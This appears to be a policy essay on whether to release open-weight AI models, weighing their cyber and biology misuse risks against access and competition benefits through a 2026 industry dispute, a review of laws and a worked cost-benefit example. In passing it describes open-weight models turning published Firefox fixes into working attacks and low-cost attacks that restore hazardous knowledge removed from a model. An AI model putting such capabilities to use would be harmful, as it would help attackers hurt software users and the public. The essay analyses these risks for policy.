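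This extrapolation could easily be wrong. AISI warns that it can't tell from its figures whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The figures also apply only to cybersecurity. For biology, the closest evidence is SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, which suggested a lag of a few months.

### The July 2026 dispute

In July 2026, the US government was considering action against Chinese open-weight models, and Kimi K3 had just come close to the leading American models at a much lower price. On 24 July, technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

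The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also say that open weights let a start-up, university or hospital build on a strong model without training one, and keep control of its own data. They warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and give a few companies control of critical technology. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

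The Hugging Face lockout is good evidence for the first argument, since the responders could finish their work only with an open-weight model. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker. They say that openness lets many people find and repair a model's faults, as it does with program code. Users of a program are safer once they install the repaired version, but an attacker can keep using an old open-weight model after researchers make a safer one.

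Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control.

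Amodei disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all models that are capable enough, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. He accepts that such testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's cooperation.

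Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its closed-model business. On the other side, Nvidia gains chip customers from open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

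Amodei's proposal to let testing decide is reasonable, but a test can only show what the model can do, such as find software flaws or help with a difficult experiment. Whether defenders will use that help before attackers do depends on how fast people can repair software or produce vaccines. Those speeds differ so much that a general claim about attackers and defenders is of little use.

### Attackers and defenders in software

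A defender who finds a flaw in a program can remove it for good. The program's maker writes the fix once and can send it to every user at almost no cost. A model that finds flaws therefore gives defenders a lasting benefit if they find the flaws first and users install the fixes.

Early access seems to help them do so. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large American firms that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model, each of the 13 disclosed about 36 extra flaws a month, on a base of 29. The gain shrank to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which is probably fairer. Both comparisons are limited because Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and because they count disclosed flaws rather than prevented attacks.

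Open-weight models can make it briefly dangerous to publish a security fix, because attackers can use a model to turn the fix into an attack before users install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

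How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly people install updates. Suppose defenders get a capable closed model first and repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. A quarter of the systems are still vulnerable if a comparable open-weight model appears after four months, and an eighth are if it appears after six. If the first developer had published the weights on the first day, all of the systems would still have been vulnerable when attackers got the model.

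Many organisations repair their systems much more slowly than that. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right about different organisations, since a browser company with automatic updates may gain from an open-weight model, while a hospital with old equipment may only become easier to attack.

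After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He took the heavy workload of security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

### Attackers and defenders in biology

Knowing how a virus could harm people doesn't make them less vulnerable to it, and their immune systems can't be updated remotely like software. Defenders have to notice an outbreak, identify the cause, design a vaccine, test it in human trials, manufacture it and give it to millions or billions of people.

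An AI model helps most with vaccine design, which may already be one of the quickest steps. Scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. A better model could shorten some of the other steps, for instance by predicting which candidates will fail, but it can't enrol volunteers or fill vials. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that after a deliberate release of a pathogen, many people would die before a vaccine arrived.

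This supports Amodei's worry about defence, but his argument also depends on the attack being quick. Attackers have to do physical work too, so the asymmetry between attack and defence is more convincing for a specialist with laboratory skills than for novices like those in the Boston trial.

Defenders can also act before an attack by screening DNA orders, watching for unusual outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. A head start in biology is useful only if they use it for such work. Much of this work can also be done with a closed model, because most of the people doing it belong to institutions a provider could verify. The exceptions are the small and foreign laboratories that trusted access programmes tend to leave out.

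### Policy options

A government can leave the release decision to developers or take part in it. The table compares four approaches.

| Option | Best argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No added restriction | Preserves research, competition and cheap access | Small increases in risk can add up without anyone checking the total |
| Mandatory testing of capable models | Leaves harmless models alone and treats open and closed ones alike | A weak test gives false reassurance, and foreign developers may not take part |
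| Staged release, with vetted or closed access before the weights | Gives defenders time and reveals problems while the developer can still withdraw the model | A rival may publish first, and the delay helps little where defence is slow |
| Withholding the weights | Keeps monitoring and withdrawal possible | Shuts out people who can't get trusted access and gives more power to a few companies |

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* adds a practical objection to the last option. If other countries that can build such models allow their release, the risk remains whatever the United States does. Some people who advised NTIA also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

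Several proposals combine testing with staged release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes stricter release conditions as a model's capabilities and risks increase. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Both proposals depend on testing modified versions of models, which is still rare.

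### The law in force

The European Union comes closest to mandatory testing. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two.

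That exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Some capable open-weight models may fall below this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, roughly half the threshold. The European Commission can decide to add a model below the threshold to the category.

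Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting a closed model can end its use in Europe, but restricting an open-weight model stops only official distribution, since people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore recommends that open-weight developers concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model, according to Özcan and colleagues.

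In the United States, no federal law requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. In August 2026 the White House gave AI companies a voluntary testing framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it covers closed American models with the strongest cyber capabilities and leaves out American open-weight models, although officials might review one later if it made a breakthrough. The government still hadn't published the framework in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers. If the reports are right, the government tests closed models but not open-weight ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release.

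State laws mostly require disclosure. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes similar laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, with reports due within 72 hours in New York and independent audits required in Illinois.

The federal debate since July has mainly concerned Chinese models. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two congressional committee chairmen want to ban the models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, but neither would stop an attacker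 from downloading a model.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose a developer has finished a model that, if released, would be the strongest open-weight model in both virology and cybersecurity. The developer can keep the model closed and run a trusted access programme, publish the weights after removing the hazardous knowledge, or publish them unchanged. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. "Open-weight benefit" includes competition, privacy and cheap access.

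In virology, the developer worries mainly about a lone specialist. It estimates that publishing the model unchanged would add a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, or $500 million a year in expected harm.

| Virology | Open-weight benefit | Benefit to virologists | Added expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed with trusted access | 0 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Open with virology removed | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
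| Open unchanged | 100 | 60 | 500 | −340 |

Removing the knowledge is the best choice here. It makes the model much less useful to virologists, but the public keeps an open-weight model and the expected harm falls by 90%.

The choice depends heavily on that 90%. If attackers could restore enough knowledge to bring back more than 19% of the original harm, the closed model would be better. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used few resources, so the developer should test the 90% assumption most thoroughly. Publishing the model unchanged would be best if the added harm were below about $56 million a year, which corresponds to a 1-in-18,000 chance of the outbreak. The most likely reason for such a low figure is that another open-weight model already offers the same help.

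In cybersecurity, the developer is more worried about novices who use the model as an agent. It expects disasters to be more frequent but much smaller, with harm totaling $800 million a year if it publishes the model unchanged. Because hacking skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming, removing it from the model reduces the benefit of releasing the weights and still leaves 70% of the harm.

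| Cybersecurity | Open-weight benefit | Benefit to defenders | Added expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed with trusted access | 0 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Open with cyber knowledge removed | 60 | 10 | 560 | −490 |
| Open unchanged | 100 | 150 | 800 | −550 |

Here the developer should keep the model closed, at least at first. Removing the dual-use knowledge and releasing the weights would be better only if the removal eliminated more than about 92% of the harm without making the model worse at programming, and no published method has been shown to come close to that.

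Publishing the model unchanged becomes the best choice once the added harm falls below about $168 million a year. If defenders use their early access to repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, and the harm falls in proportion, it reaches that level after about four and a half months. If hospitals and utilities don't install the fixes, or if programmers add new flaws as fast as others remove old ones, it may never fall that far. Waiting reduces the harm much less in virology, because people don't become immune just because time passes.

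The developer can't publish the weights for one subject and withhold them for the other, so it has to combine the two answers. With these figures, it should offer the closed model to verified users for about five months and then publish a version without the virology. Removing the virology is easier if the developer trained it into a separate module that it can delete.

A rival could undermine the plan by publishing an equally capable model after two months without removing any dual-use knowledge. The marginal risk of the developer's own release would then fall sharply in both fields, and the developer would have little reason to withhold anything. Its release would look harmless by comparison, and the next developer could cite both models as the baseline.
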